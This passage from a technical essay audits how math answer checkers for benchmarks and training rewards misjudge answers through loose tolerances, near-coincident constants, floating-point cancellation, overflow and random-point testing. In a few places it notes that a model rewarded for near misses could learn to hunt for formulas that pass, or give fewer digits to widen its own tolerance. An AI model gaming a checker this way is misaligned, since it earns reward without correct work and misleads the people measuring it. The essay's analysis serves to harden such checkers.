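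Much of that disagreement comes from giving a checker input it isn't set up to read. The plain-expression configuration rejected 93.8% of one group of variants built from LaTeX fractions, which the audit doesn't count as a defect. The LaTeX configuration accepted 75.1% of answers inside `\boxed{}`, the plain one 8.0% and strip-string none. For scientific notation, the figures were 100%, 0% and 0%. The audit treats these as undocumented differences in the input each program is set up to read, but they still affect an engineer who swaps one checker for another.

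Among the inputs that the LaTeX configuration is meant to handle, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. The configuration rejected `\frac{1}{2}` when a full stop or a line break followed it. A few lines of code that tidy the end of the string might remove many of these false rejections.

The audit also counted cases in which a checker returned no verdict, which affects how the acceptance rates should be interpreted. On the 31,266 equivalent pairs, sympy-cascade returned a verdict for 27,299, or 87%, while the other three checkers returned one for every pair. If the rate excludes missing verdicts, a checker that crashes on difficult input looks better than one that processes the input and gets some of it wrong. Checkers with similar overall error failed in different ways, some by rejecting equivalent answers and others by not finishing. Both failures usually result in a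 reward of 0 in training, but they need different fixes.

On the equivalent pairs that both judged, strip-string and sympy-cascade disagreed only 0.4% of the time. The cascade's algebra and numerical comparison therefore recognised hardly any right answers that text matching had missed, while its tolerance accepted every off-by-one answer above 10,000. The tolerance seems to do more harm than good here, but the test somewhat understates its benefit, because rewrites that preserve the meaning exactly never include the rounded decimals that a tolerance is meant to accept.

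The audit has other limits, several of which its author acknowledges. It has a single author. The checker with the step is a reference implementation of the cascade design, so the finding applies to a deployed checker only if that checker has the same rule. `math_equal` does, and the algebra above predicts the same step for it. The audit trained no models, so it doesn't show how much these errors matter when the verdict is a reward. The acceptance rates also don't measure how often the errors affect real answers, because the author wrote the rewrites rather than sampling them from model outputs.

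### Constants that nearly coincide

Closed-form constants have no threshold like $1/\tau$, because two different constants can be arbitrarily close. Some short expressions are well-known near-matches. The fraction 22/7 exceeds π by 4 parts in 10,000, and 355/113 exceeds it by less than 1 part in 10 million. The sum $\pi^4+\pi^5$ is 403.428776, and $e^6$ is 403.428793.

Programs can find many more. Stoutemyer (2021), in *How to hunt wild constants*, surveys tools that take a decimal number and search for a formula with that value. Such tools regularly return what he calls impostors, formulas that agree with the number to several digits but are not its true value. In one of his examples the input is the sum of an infinite series that Mathematica could not evaluate, about 7.0895774. The search program RIES rounded this input to 18 digits and eventually found a formula that matched all of them,

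$$-\frac{\pi}{\cos(\pi/\sqrt{2})} - \pi\cos(\pi/\sqrt{2}).$$

Before that, it listed fifteen wrong expressions close to the sum of the series, in rough order of complexity. The second, $4\sqrt{\pi}$, is too large by 0.000238. At $\tau = 10^{-4}$, a checker would accept it and every later expression on the list.

Another of Stoutemyer's examples is closer still. He entered ten digits of

$$1 - \frac{3\sqrt{3}}{1+\sqrt{3}+\pi} \approx 0.11534425658$$

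into WolframAlpha, and it proposed

$$\frac{11-7\pi+2\pi^2}{\pi(21+\pi)} \approx 0.11534425649.$$

These two differ by less than one part in a billion, so even Python's default tolerance of $10^{-9}$ counts them as equal.

| Two different constants | Relative gap | Strictest tolerance from the table above that accepts them | Equal after rounding to 6 decimal places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22/7 and π | $4.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | $10^{-3}$ | No |
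| $4\sqrt{\pi}$ and the series | $3.4 \times 10^{-5}$ | $10^{-4}$ | No |
| 355/113 and π | $8.5 \times 10^{-8}$ | $10^{-6}$ | Yes |
| $\pi^4+\pi^5$ and $e^6$ | $4.4 \times 10^{-8}$ | $10^{-6}$ | No |
| WolframAlpha's proposal and the original | $7.6 \times 10^{-10}$ | $10^{-9}$ | Yes |

The two values in the $e^6$ pair are closer to each other, in relative terms, than 355/113 is to π, but they still fail the rounding test. They are around 400, so six decimal places amount to nine significant digits.

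It would be fair to object that no model is going to answer $e^6$ when the reference is $\pi^4+\pi^5$. But some quite ordinary mistakes land just as close. The sum of $1/(n^2+a^2)$ over all whole numbers $n$, positive and negative, is

$$\sum_{n=-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n^2+a^2} = \frac{\pi}{a}\coth(\pi a).$$

A model that replaces the sum with an integral gets $\pi/a$, which wrongly omits the factor $\coth(\pi a)$. That factor approaches 1 quickly as $a$ grows, and the relative error is roughly $2e^{-2\pi a}$. For $a=1$ the error is about 0.4%, and every tolerance in the table rejects the answer. For $a=2$ it is $7 \times 10^{-6}$, which both `math_equal` and ASyMOB's numerical test accept. For $a=3$ it is $1.3 \times 10^{-8}$, and for $a=4$ it is $2.4 \times 10^{-11}$, well within Python's default tolerance. The reasoning is equally wrong in each case. Approximations that drop a small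 term generally cause the same problem, and that term is often the reason a question requires an exact value.

All the pairs so far differ within the first 16 digits, so binary64 can tell them apart and the errors come only from the tolerance. Some pairs agree for longer, as $e^{\pi\sqrt{163}}$ does with a whole number, and for those a checker needs more digits. A smaller $\tau$ would reject more of the wrong answers, but a value like $10^{-14}$ can also reject correct ones, because the computed values of two equal constants can differ by more than that. Barker chose $10^{-9}$ on the assumption that a good numerical algorithm loses no more than about half of the available digits. A formula written by a language model was not designed as a numerical algorithm, so it may lose more.

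### The odds of passing by luck

How often will a wrong answer that has nothing to do with the right one happen to fall inside the tolerance? A rough estimate needs an assumption about where wrong answers lie. Suppose that they have the right sign and are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over $k$ powers of ten, with the reference among them. The accepted values run from $r(1-\tau)$ to $r(1+\tau)$, and the probability of landing there is

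$$\frac{1}{k}\log_{10}\frac{1+\tau}{1-\tau} \approx \frac{0.87\,\tau}{k}.$$

Even if all wrong answers have the same order of magnitude as the right one, so that $k=1$, the probability of accepting a wrong answer by chance is about 1 in 11,500 at $\tau = 10^{-4}$ and 1 in 58,000 at ASyMOB's tolerance. On a benchmark with 1,000 wrong constant answers, the expected number accepted by chance is below 0.1. A training run that grades a million wrong numerical answers at $\tau = 10^{-4}$ would reward about 87 of them.

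To judge whether a match is accidental, Stoutemyer scores the formula's complexity roughly in digits, adding the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers and about 1 for each constant, function or operator. He then subtracts this score from the number of digits to which the formula agrees with the target. If the result is large, the match is unlikely to be an accident. The formula $4\sqrt{\pi}$ scores a little under 4 and agrees with the series to four digits, so the margin is about zero, and a search through many formulas should turn up coincidences like this. A tolerance of $10^{-4}$ requires about four digits of agreement, which on Stoutemyer's measure is weak evidence for any answer much longer than $4\sqrt{\pi}$.

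The two estimates are compatible. A single wrong answer written without regard to the target almost never passes, but a search through thousands of formulas for one that comes close will succeed. A model rewarded for near misses in training could learn to do something similar. For benchmark scores, chance matches are a minor concern compared with errors that tend to fall near the right answer, such as miscounts by one, slips in the last digits and neglected small terms. A calculation that treats wrong answers as random can't show how common these errors are.

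### What tolerances are for

Checkers still need tolerances, because some right answers differ from the reference and a checker without any tolerance rejects them all. *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (2026) proves that when a test of scientific software compares a difference with one threshold, lowering the threshold catches more faulty programs but also flags more correct ones, and raising it does the reverse. This result also applies to answer checkers. The paper describes it as a trade-off that engineering can't remove.

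The tolerance that is too loose for counting subsets is too strict for some questions based on measured quantities, so no single value of $\tau$ handles both. For example, a stone that falls 20 metres takes 2.0203 seconds if gravity is 9.8 m/s², and 2.0193 seconds if it is 9.81. Both values of $g$ are in common use, so both answers are right unless the question specifies one. They differ by 5 parts in 10,000, and `math_equal` rejects one when the other is the reference. The same problem arises with the area of a circle of radius 10 if the reference comes from a textbook that uses 3.14 for π. The reference is then 314, and `math_equal` rejects 314.159.

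Rounded references also need an allowance, and here the reference itself indicates how much. If somebody has correctly rounded the true value to $d$ decimal places, the true value lies within half a unit of the last place:

$$|c-r| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10^{-d}.$$

For the reference 33.3, this allows a difference of 0.05, so the exact answer 100/3 passes. That is 0.15% of the answer, but the allowed difference would be about 4% for a reference of 0.12, so again no fixed relative tolerance is equivalent.

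A checker can't safely apply this rule to every decimal. A Math-Verify user suggested inferring the precision from whichever answer is a decimal and rounding the other to match, so that 0.3 would count as 1/3. hynky1999, a maintainer of the library, decided against this because it could cause many false acceptances. He advised stating the required number of decimals in the prompt and preparing the reference answers accordingly. The risk is greatest when the decimal is the candidate answer, because a model could then widen its own tolerance by giving fewer digits, and 3 would pass for π. Taking the precision only from the reference avoids this, but a stored 0.5 may be a rounded measurement or exactly one half, and the text is the same in both cases.

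When a question asks for a decimal, its author can say how many places are needed. A third kind of allowance covers the checker's own rounding errors, though STACK suggests avoiding some of them by computing with fractions and converting to a decimal only for display.

### A tolerance for each type of answer

The right tolerance depends on the type of reference answer. Whole numbers and fractions need none. Python's integers and fractions are exact at any size, so comparing 16,384 with 16,383 as integers correctly shows that they differ. An exact test avoids the trade-off between accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones, because every right answer equals the reference. A decimal like 0.75 can go through the same test if the reference is 3/4.

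For a rounded decimal, the tolerance should be half a unit in the last place, and for a measured quantity it should be whatever the question's author considers reasonable. For a closed-form constant, the tolerance only needs to cover the error of evaluating it, which is usually far less than $10^{-4}$. If the reference is exactly 0, a relative tolerance is useless, and the checker needs either algebra or an absolute tolerance chosen for that question.

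The disabled rule in inclusionAI's copy of `math_equal` was a step in this direction. It would accept 100/3 for a reference of 33.3 if the model gave 100/3 as a decimal. But it rounds the candidate before comparing, so it would also accept 2.7 for a reference of 3, which an exact comparison would reject.

The checker needs the answer's type to choose among these rules, but it can't always determine the type of a decimal from the stored text. Whoever writes the question knows whether 0.5 means exactly one half or an instrument reading, and can store the type with the answer.

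## How cancellation and rounding corrupt the computed values

A tolerance check compares two computed numbers, and rounding can make a correct formula evaluate to a wrong number. Kahan (2006), the main architect of the IEEE 754 standard, remarks that rounding errors are invisible in a program's text and exist only in the mind of whoever analyses it.

### How a rounding error grows

For a basic operation whose result stays in binary64's normal range, the rounding bound takes the form

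$$fl(a \circ b) = (a \circ b)(1+\delta), \qquad |\delta| \le u = 2^{-53},$$

where $\circ$ stands for addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. But $a$ and $b$ usually carry errors from earlier steps, so the program actually holds $a(1+\delta_1)$ and $b(1+\delta_2)$. If it multiplies them, the relative errors roughly add up, to at most about $3u$. If it subtracts them, it computes

$$\bigl(a(1+\delta_1) - b(1+\delta_2)\bigr)(1+\delta_3).$$

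Subtracting the true difference $a-b$, dividing by it and dropping the products of two errors leaves the relative error

$$\frac{a\delta_1 - b\delta_2}{a-b} + \delta_3, \qquad \text{which is at most about} \qquad u\,\frac{|a|+|b|}{|a-b|} + u.$$

Subtracting $b$ from $a$ magnifies the earlier relative errors by a factor of $(|a| + |b|)/|a - b|$. For Cardano's difference, 2.7320508 − 0.7320508, the factor is 1.7, which is harmless. For two numbers that agree to ten digits, it is about $2 \times 10^{10}$, and only five or six correct digits remain.

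*What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Goldberg, 1991) illustrates the effect by computing $b^2-4ac$ in three-digit decimal arithmetic for $a = 1.22$, $b = 3.34$ and $c = 2.28$. The two terms are 11.1556 and 11.1264, which round to 11.2 and 11.1, so the computed difference is 0.1 instead of 0.0292. With three decimal digits $u$ is 0.005, so the bound allows an error of about 380%, and the actual error is 242%. The subtraction 11.2 − 11.1 is exact, so all of the error comes from rounding the two products. Rounding changed each product by less than half a percent, but that error became large relative to the difference once the leading digits cancelled.

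Subtracting nearly equal numbers $a$ and $b$ that already carry rounding error can leave a result with a large relative error, which Goldberg calls catastrophic cancellation. If $a$ and $b$ carry no rounding error, the difference is accurate however many digits cancel, and he calls the cancellation benign.

### A right answer that evaluates to zero

Suppose the reference answer is $2\sin^2(x/2)/x^2$ and a model's answer is $(1-\cos x)/x^2$. The two are equal because $\cos x = 1 - 2\sin^2(x/2)$. At $x = 10^{-8}$, both equal 0.5 to more digits than binary64 can hold.

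The true cosine of $10^{-8}$ is $1 - 5 \times 10^{-17}$. The nearest binary64 numbers are 1 and $1 - 1.11 \times 10^{-16}$, and 1 is slightly closer, so the program stores 1. The computed value of $1 - \cos x$ is then 0, and so is the whole candidate answer. The reference contains no subtraction and evaluates to 0.5. A checker that uses this test point rejects the right answer at any relative tolerance below 100%.

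The candidate's values at nearby points are no better:

| $x$ | Computed $(1-\cos x)/x^2$ | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.4999999970 | $5 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.5000445 | $9 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| $1.2 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.771 | 54% |
| $1.1 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.918 | 84% |
| $1.0 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0 | 100% |

The formula is a standard classroom example. *Error due to subtraction*, a teaching notebook, uses $x = 10^{-8}$, *double catastrophe*, a short C program, uses $1.1 \times 10^{-8}$, and *Demonstration of rounding error issues* uses $1.2 \times 10^{-8}$, taken from Higham's textbook. The results change abruptly with $x$ because the computed $1 - \cos x$ can only change in steps of $1.11 \times 10^{-16}$. At the two middle points it equals exactly one step, and dividing that by slightly different values of $x^2$ gives two different wrong results.

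For small $x$, the relative error can reach about $1.1 \times 10^{-16}/x^2$. This is within `math_equal`'s tolerance of $10^{-4}$ as long as $x$ is above about $10^{-6}$. A test point drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 would fall below that about once in a million draws. The risk is greater when the small number comes from the question, as it might in a physics problem.

### Formulas that can be repaired and formulas that cannot

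The function in this example is perfectly well behaved. Numerical analysts measure how sensitive a function is to its input by the condition number,

$$\kappa = \left|\frac{x f'(x)}{f(x)}\right|,$$

which is the relative change in the output divided by a small relative change in the input. For $(1-\cos x)/x^2$ near zero, $\kappa$ is about $x^2/6$, so an error in $x$ has almost no effect. The digits are lost because of the way the formula is written, and another way of writing it keeps them.

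*Class 3*, a set of lecture notes on numerical stability, separates the error that a function's conditioning makes unavoidable from the error that a poor algorithm adds. The notes multiply and divide $1-\cos x$ by $1+\cos x$ and obtain

$$1-\cos x = \frac{\sin^2 x}{1+\cos x},$$

where nothing cancels for small $x$. In the notes' example the true value is about $1.25 \times 10^{-7}$, and the new form has a relative error of about $6 \times 10^{-18}$.

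Sometimes no rearrangement helps. When a program evaluates $\cos(10^{15}\sqrt{2})$ in binary64, numbers near $10^{15}\sqrt{2}$ are 0.25 apart, and the computed argument is off by about 0.2 radians. The cosine can then be wrong in its first digit, because the program loses the information before it calls the cosine function.

Rounding is less of a problem for test points than for constants. When a checker substitutes 0.1 for $x$, binary64 stores a slightly different number, but both formulas receive that same number, and equal formulas have equal values there too. Binary64 also rounds constants such as $\pi$ and $\sqrt{2}$, and this error may affect one formula more than the other.

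### A wrong answer that matches zero

Cancellation can also make two different answers agree. Let the reference answer be

$$\sqrt{10^{16}+1} - 10^8 \approx 5 \times 10^{-9}.$$

Binary64 numbers just above $10^{16}$ are 2 apart, so $10^{16}+1$ rounds to $10^{16}$. Its square root is exactly $10^8$, and the difference is exactly 0. A checker that evaluates the reference this way accepts the candidate answer 0, which a model reaches if it neglects the 1 under the root. It also accepts $10^8 - \sqrt{10^{16}+1}$, which has the wrong sign. With a purely relative tolerance it would reject

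$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{10^{16}+1} + 10^8},$$

which is the reference answer written without the subtraction and computes to $5 \times 10^{-9}$. In this case the checker gets every verdict the wrong way round.

Subtracting the candidate from the reference and testing whether the result is zero, or very small, does not avoid this problem. The answers $10^{20}(\sqrt{2})^2$ and $2 \times 10^{20}$ are equal, but their computed difference in binary64 is 32,768, the gap between neighbouring binary64 numbers near $2 \times 10^{20}$. In the previous example, the computed difference was 0 even though the answers were different.

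The number has to be compared with a scale, and the cancellation bound gives a rough one, $u(|a|+|b|)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the terms that the program subtracts. For the pair at $10^{20}$, the scale is about 44,000, so a difference of 32,768 is not evidence that the answers differ. For $\sqrt{10^{16}+1} - 10^8$, it is $2.2 \times 10^{-8}$, so the computed 0 is compatible with a true value of $5 \times 10^{-9}$. For $(1-\cos x)/x^2$ at $x = 10^{-8}$, the terms are $1/x^2$ and $\cos x/x^2$, both about $10^{16}$, and the scale is 2.2. The computed 0 therefore shows only that the true value is roughly between −2.2 and 2.2, a range that includes 0.5.

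A relative tolerance scales with the final values of the two answers, after cancellation. The right scale depends on the largest terms inside the formulas, but a function such as Python's `isclose` doesn't receive those terms.

### The quadratic formula, recomputed

Large coefficients can cause cancellation even at ordinary test points. Nguyen, Sundararajah and Gulzar (2026) illustrate this with the quadratic formula in *Assessing Large Language Models for Stabilizing Numerical Expressions in Scientific Software*. For $a = c = 1$ and $b$ above $10^5$, they report a root of −0.00010000000111176632 from the usual formula and −0.0001000000100000001 from a more stable version.

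These digits don't fit the stated coefficients. The smaller root of $x^2+bx+1$ is close to $-1/b$, so a root near −0.0001 belongs to $b = 10^4$. With that $b$, the usual formula in binary64 gives exactly the first number that Nguyen and colleagues print. The true root is −0.00010000000100000002, so their second number has also lost a zero. Their point about cancellation stands, and it becomes stronger as $b$ grows:

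| $b$ | Smaller root by the usual formula | True root, approximately | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | $-1.00000001112 \times 10^{-4}$ | $-1.00000001000 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| $10^5$ | $-1.00000033854 \times 10^{-5}$ | $-1.00000000010 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| $10^6$ | $-1.0000076 \times 10^{-6}$ | $-10^{-6}$ | $7.6 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| $10^7$ | $-9.97 \times 10^{-8}$ | $-10^{-7}$ | 0.35% |
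| $10^8$ | $-7.45 \times 10^{-9}$ | $-10^{-8}$ | 25% |
| $10^9$ | 0 | $-10^{-9}$ | 100% |

The program subtracts $b$ from $\sqrt{b^2-4}$. Both numbers are about $b$ in size, and they differ by about $2/b$, so the magnification factor is about $b^2$. Each further digit in $b$ can therefore make two more digits of the root wrong. The root for $b = 10^4$ already fails at Python's default tolerance of $10^{-9}$. `math_equal` accepts the first three errors and rejects the rest.

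Goldberg gives the usual remedy. For positive $b$, the program computes the smaller root as

$$\frac{2c}{-b-\sqrt{b^2-4ac}},$$

in which the two terms of the denominator have the same sign and add up. This form is accurate in all six rows.

Coefficients this large occur in tests of language models. Shalyt and colleagues generate variants of ASyMOB problems by replacing symbols with random whole numbers of up to ten digits. If $A$ were a ten-digit number in an answer containing $\sqrt{A^2x^2+1} - Ax$, the difference would compute to 0 at every test point near 1.

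Cancellation affects one of the benchmark's own identities, a sinh expression that always equals 1 in exact arithmetic and contains $\log\left(Qx + \sqrt{Q^2x^2+1}\right)$. At $Qx = 10^8$ the expression evaluates to almost exactly 1. At $Qx = -10^8$ the sum inside the logarithm cancels to 0, the logarithm becomes minus infinity, and NumPy returns infinity for the whole expression.

### Numbers too large or too small for the format

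ASyMOB's reference answer $e^{838310/4}$ and the wrong answer $e^{838310/2}$ both overflow to infinity, and this isn't unusual. The original question has the answer $e^{1/4}$, and the version with symbols has the answer $A e^{C/4}$. The largest binary64 number is about $e^{709.78}$, so the answer overflows if a variant replaces $C$ with 2,840 or more, which includes every number with five to ten digits.

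The verdict then depends on the library and on the way the checker compares:

| Computation | Result |
|---|---|
| `exp(1000)` in Python's `math` module | Raises an error |
| `1e200 * 1e200` in Python | Infinity, without a warning |
| `exp(1000)` in NumPy | Infinity, with a warning |
| `exp(1000)` evaluated in SymPy | A finite number, about $2 \times 10^{434}$ |
| The same SymPy number converted to binary64 | Infinity |
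| Infinity compared with infinity by `isclose`, in Python or NumPy | Equal |
| Infinity minus infinity, tested against a limit | NaN, so not equal |

If a checker subtracts one answer from the other, an answer that overflows doesn't match an identical copy of itself. A checker based on Python's `math` module stops with an error, and if it handles errors as `math_equal` does, it rejects the answer. Comparing the logarithms of the two exponentials would avoid these problems, since 209,577.5 and 419,155 are easy to tell apart.

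Underflow is the same problem at the other end of the range, and programmers are less likely to notice it. Any positive number below about $e^{-745}$ becomes 0, so $e^{-800}$ and $e^{-900}$ match, although the first is $e^{100}$ times as large. Neither Python nor NumPy warns about this by default. A safeguard that rejects infinities, like the one in NVIDIA's sample grader, doesn't catch underflow because 0 is finite.

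An overflow partway through a calculation can prevent it from returning the correct value, even when that value is of moderate size. The quotient $e^{1000}/e^{999}$ equals $e$, but NumPy divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN. The same happens to $(e^x - e^{-x})/(e^x + e^{-x})$ at $x = 800$, while the equivalent $\tanh x$ gives 1. A checker that compared these two forms at that point would reject a correct answer.

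### Counting the lost bits

Relative error is awkward near zero and meaningless for infinities, so tools that study rounding often count floating-point numbers instead. Panchekha, Sachez-Stern and colleagues (2015), in *Automatically Improving Accuracy for Floating Point Expressions*, adopt a measure from STOKE, a program optimiser. For a computed value $x$ and the correctly rounded true value $y$, the bits of error are

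$$E(x,y) = \log_2 \left|\{z \in \mathbb{F} : \min(x,y) \le z \le \max(x,y)\}\right|,$$

where $\mathbb{F}$ is the set of floating-point numbers in the format. If $x$ and $y$ are identical, the set has one member and the error is 0 bits. If they are neighbours, it is 1 bit, and if they are $n$ steps apart, it is $\log_2(n+1)$. The result is roughly the number of bits at the end of the answer that are useless.

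For the roots in the quadratic table, the errors are 23, 31, 35, 45, 50 and 62 bits. The last exceeds the 53 bits of the significand because the measure counts floating-point numbers across different exponents, and a great many lie between 0 and $10^{-9}$. Nguyen and colleagues cap the error at 53 bits and convert it to a percentage, $100(1-e/53)$, so 10.6 bits of error count as 80% accuracy. *What is Error?*, the documentation for Panchekha and colleagues' tool Herbie, divides by 64 instead, so percentages from the two sources are not comparable.

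On this scale, the relative tolerance is about 39 bits for `math_equal`, about 37 for ASyMOB's numerical test, and about 23 for Python's default.

Panchekha and colleagues found that almost all inputs they tried gave either fewer than 8 bits of error or more than 48. All three tolerances accept values with the smaller error and reject those with the larger. If answers written by language models behave similarly, choosing between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-9}$ will seldom prevent a false rejection due to rounding, and the choice of test point will matter much more. But the inputs in that experiment covered the whole range of binary64, including extremely large and small numbers that an answer checker would rarely use.

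### Herbie, a tool that rewrites formulas

Panchekha and colleagues built Herbie to find accurate rewrites of formulas automatically. It evaluates a formula at 256 random inputs, once in ordinary floating point and once with enough digits to determine the true result. It then measures how much error each operation would cause if its inputs were exact, which identifies the step that loses accuracy. Herbie applies algebraic rules at that step (the original release had 126), simplifies the results and keeps the versions that are most accurate for at least one input.

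A rule that often helps is

$$x-y \;\to\; \frac{x^2-y^2}{x+y}.$$

Herbie uses algebra to rewrite $\sqrt{x+1}-\sqrt{x}$ as $1/(\sqrt{x+1}+\sqrt{x})$, which fixes the reference answer that computed to 0 at $x = 10^{16}$. When algebra doesn't help, Herbie tries the first terms of a power series. Finally, it may combine several versions into one program that chooses between them based on the size of the input.

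Panchekha and colleagues tested Herbie on 28 problems from a textbook by Richard Hamming, and it improved accuracy on all of them, by up to 60 bits. Hamming gives solutions to 11 of the problems. Herbie's solution was less accurate than his in two cases and more accurate in three.

Herbie's developers collected 118 formulas from physics papers, standard definitions and approximations to special functions, and found that 75 had significant inaccuracies. Herbie, unmodified, improved 54 of the 75. This is fairly good evidence that formulas written without floating point in mind often lose digits at some inputs. The developers did not establish whether this happens at realistic inputs, so the share that would mislead a checker at ordinary test points is probably smaller.

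Software libraries contain such formulas too. Math.js, a JavaScript library, computed part of the cosine of a complex number from $e^{-y}-e^{y}$, which cancelled to 0 for small $y$. Its developers accepted a correction found with Herbie.

Herbie would not make a good answer checker, though, because it can use truncated power series, which are only approximations, so its output may not equal its input. Its algebraic rules have also been a concern. *Better Together* (2023) describes work to make them sound, so that Herbie applies a rule only where it can establish that the rule's conditions hold, such as a nonzero denominator. The paper's comparison covers Herbie's suite of 289 test programs.

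Herbie also aims for average accuracy over many inputs, which can make the worst case less accurate. *Combining Tools for Optimization and Analysis of Floating-Point Computations* (2018) pairs it with Daisy, a tool that proves upper limits on rounding error. Herbie's rewriting lowered the proven limit for 23 of the 71 test programs, while Daisy's own rewriting lowered it for 33. Herbie's rewriting sometimes made the limit much larger.

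### Language models as rewriters

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether language models can do what Herbie does, which is to rewrite an expression so that it loses fewer digits without changing its meaning. They built 2,037 expressions by inserting formulas from Herbie's test suite into one another, and asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-OSS 120B, GPT-4o mini and Phi4 14B to rewrite each one. Together with a second task, the experiment used about 469,000 prompts.

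On average, the original expressions were 86.2% accurate, which corresponds to about 7 bits of error. This shows that combining familiar formulas easily produces expressions that lose digits. It doesn't show how common unstable formulas are, because the source formulas come from a collection meant to test a repair tool, and expressions that were already fully accurate were excluded.

Herbie improved 93.7% of the expressions, and the models improved 67.2% between them. Claude Opus 4.8, the best single model, improved 45.5%. But the models improved 79 of the 129 expressions that Herbie could not, usually by applying a single identity that Herbie's rules lack. One of these expressions contains $(1-\cos u)/u^2$, where $u$ is a complicated logarithmic expression. Claude replaced $1-\cos u$ with $2\sin^2(u/2)$ and reduced the average error from 4.5 to 2.6 bits. Herbie kept the cosine, approximated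 the logarithms with polynomials and raised the error to 15.3 bits.

Models improved only 7.9% to 22% of expressions containing constants with many digits, compared with 88.1% for Herbie. Language models are prone to errors when copying such constants, and one wrong digit changes the value of the expression.

In the second task, the models had to find inputs that make numerical programs fail. The task compared them with FPGen, a tool built for the purpose, on 21 programs from mathematical libraries. The models found the largest error on nine programs, FPGen on another nine, and the results were similar on the remaining three. In one program, Phi4 found an input with a relative error of about $10^{18}$.

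Nguyen and colleagues used an equivalence checker to decide whether a rewrite preserved the original's meaning. It first rejected rewrites that had dropped variables or all of the original's conditions. It then gave SymPy five seconds to simplify the difference between the original and the rewrite to zero, which proved equality for only 2.1% to 6.5% of rewrites, depending on the model. Numerical tests at sampled points decided the rest. These tests treated a gap of up to four floating-point steps as rounding and anything larger as a real difference, and they recomputed small gaps with 50 digits.

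Among rewrites that passed the structural check, this procedure classified 34% to 36% of Claude's and 56% to 58% of Phi4's as not equivalent to the originals. Some of these rejections may be wrong, because the originals were collected for computing to wrong values at some inputs, and a good rewrite should give different values there. For example, the two forms of $(1-\cos x)/x^2$ differ by 62 bits at $x = 10^{-8}$. If the tests compared binary64 values and recomputed only the small gaps, as the paper's description suggests, they would count such a large gap against the better formula.

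### Which checkers are exposed

Whether the errors above can occur depends largely on when a checker converts to binary64. If it turns each formula into an ordinary Python or NumPy function and then inserts numbers, every intermediate step rounds to 53 bits, and all of these errors can occur. WeBWorK also uses ordinary floating point, as do STACK's numerical tests when they evaluate a formula with Maxima's floating-point numbers.

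SymPy can instead evaluate a whole expression to a requested number of correct digits. When terms cancel, it repeats the calculation with more digits, up to about 100 by default. It returns $5 \times 10^{-9}$ for $\sqrt{10^{16}+1}-10^8$, even if the user requests only 15 digits. `math_equal` evaluates constants this way and converts only the final results to binary64, which protects it against most cancellation but not against overflow. Math-Verify's 15-digit precision also applies to the value of the whole expression, so Math-Verify is less exposed to cancellation than binary64 arithmetic, which has a similar number of digits.

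Substituting decimals can undo this protection, because SymPy by default evaluates a function as soon as its argument is a decimal, using only the digits that the decimal carries. If a program substitutes 0.00000001 for $x$ in $(1-\cos x)/x^2$, the cosine immediately becomes 1 and the result is 0. If it substitutes the exact fraction $1/10^8$ and then evaluates the expression numerically, the result is 0.5. The risk to ASyMOB's numerical test therefore depends on whether its random values enter the formulas as decimals or as exact numbers.

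## Testing formulas at randomly chosen points

A checker that tries only $x = 9$ accepts the wrong answer $x/6$ for $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{x}$. Picking test points at random makes such coincidences rare, and for polynomials their probability has a proven upper limit.

### The limit for polynomials

Suppose the candidate and reference answers are polynomials in $x$, and let $P$ be their difference. If the answers are equal, $P$ is zero everywhere. If they aren't, $P$ has some degree $d$ and at most $d$ roots. If $r$ is a root, then $P(x) = (x-r)Q(x)$, where $Q$ has degree $d-1$. Any other root of $P$ is also a root of $Q$, since a product is zero only if one of its factors is. Factoring out each further root lowers the degree by one again, which can happen at most $d$ times in total.

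A wrong answer therefore passes only at the roots of $P$. If the checker draws $x$ uniformly from a finite set $S$ with $|S|$ elements, it picks a root with probability at most $d/|S|$.

The Schwartz–Zippel lemma gives the same limit for any number of variables:

$$\Pr\left[P(r_1, \dots, r_n) = 0\right] \le \frac{d}{|S|}.$$

Here $P$ is not the zero polynomial, the checker draws each $r_i$ independently and uniformly from $S$, and $d$ is the total degree, meaning the largest sum of exponents in any term (5 for $x^3y^2$). The proof removes one variable at a time. If $k$ is the highest power of $x_1$ in $P$, the coefficient of $x_1^k$ is a non-zero polynomial in the other variables, of degree at most $d-k$. By the lemma for $n-1$ variables, this coefficient is zero at the chosen values with probability at most $(d-k)/|S|$. If it isn't zero, substituting those values into $P$ leaves a polynomial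 of degree $k$ in $x_1$, which is zero at $r_1$ with probability at most $k/|S|$. These two bounds add up to $d/|S|$.

With $k$ independent draws, a wrong answer passes every test with probability at most

$$\left(\frac{d}{|S|}\right)^k.$$

If the difference has degree 20 and the checker draws whole numbers from 0 to 999,999, one draw misses the error with probability at most 2 in 100,000. Five draws all miss it with probability at most $3.2 \times 10^{-24}$. Even a small set is enough if the checker repeats the test. *Testing polynomial equality* (2017) requires only that $S$ have more than $2d$ elements and uses 100 draws, so the probability of missing the error is below $2^{-100}$, or about $10^{-30}$.

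DeMillo and Lipton published a version of the lemma in 1978, shortly before Zippel and Schwartz. In *The curious history of the Schwartz-Zippel lemma*, Lipton (2009) recalls that he and DeMillo were working on program testing and proved a weaker limit, $dn/|S|$, where $n$ is the number of variables.

In exact arithmetic, a single point where two polynomials differ proves that they are different. Agreement is only evidence that they are equal, though the evidence can be overwhelming. With one variable, agreement at $d+1$ distinct points proves that two polynomials of degree at most $d$ are equal, because their difference has $d+1$ roots and must be zero. With more variables, a proof takes a whole grid of points. Zippel, in *Probabilistic Algorithms for Sparse Polynomials*, states that such evaluation methods need up to $(d+1)^v$ points for $v$ variables of degree $d$ each, which is 161,051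 points for five variables of degree 10.

### Exact values without long numbers

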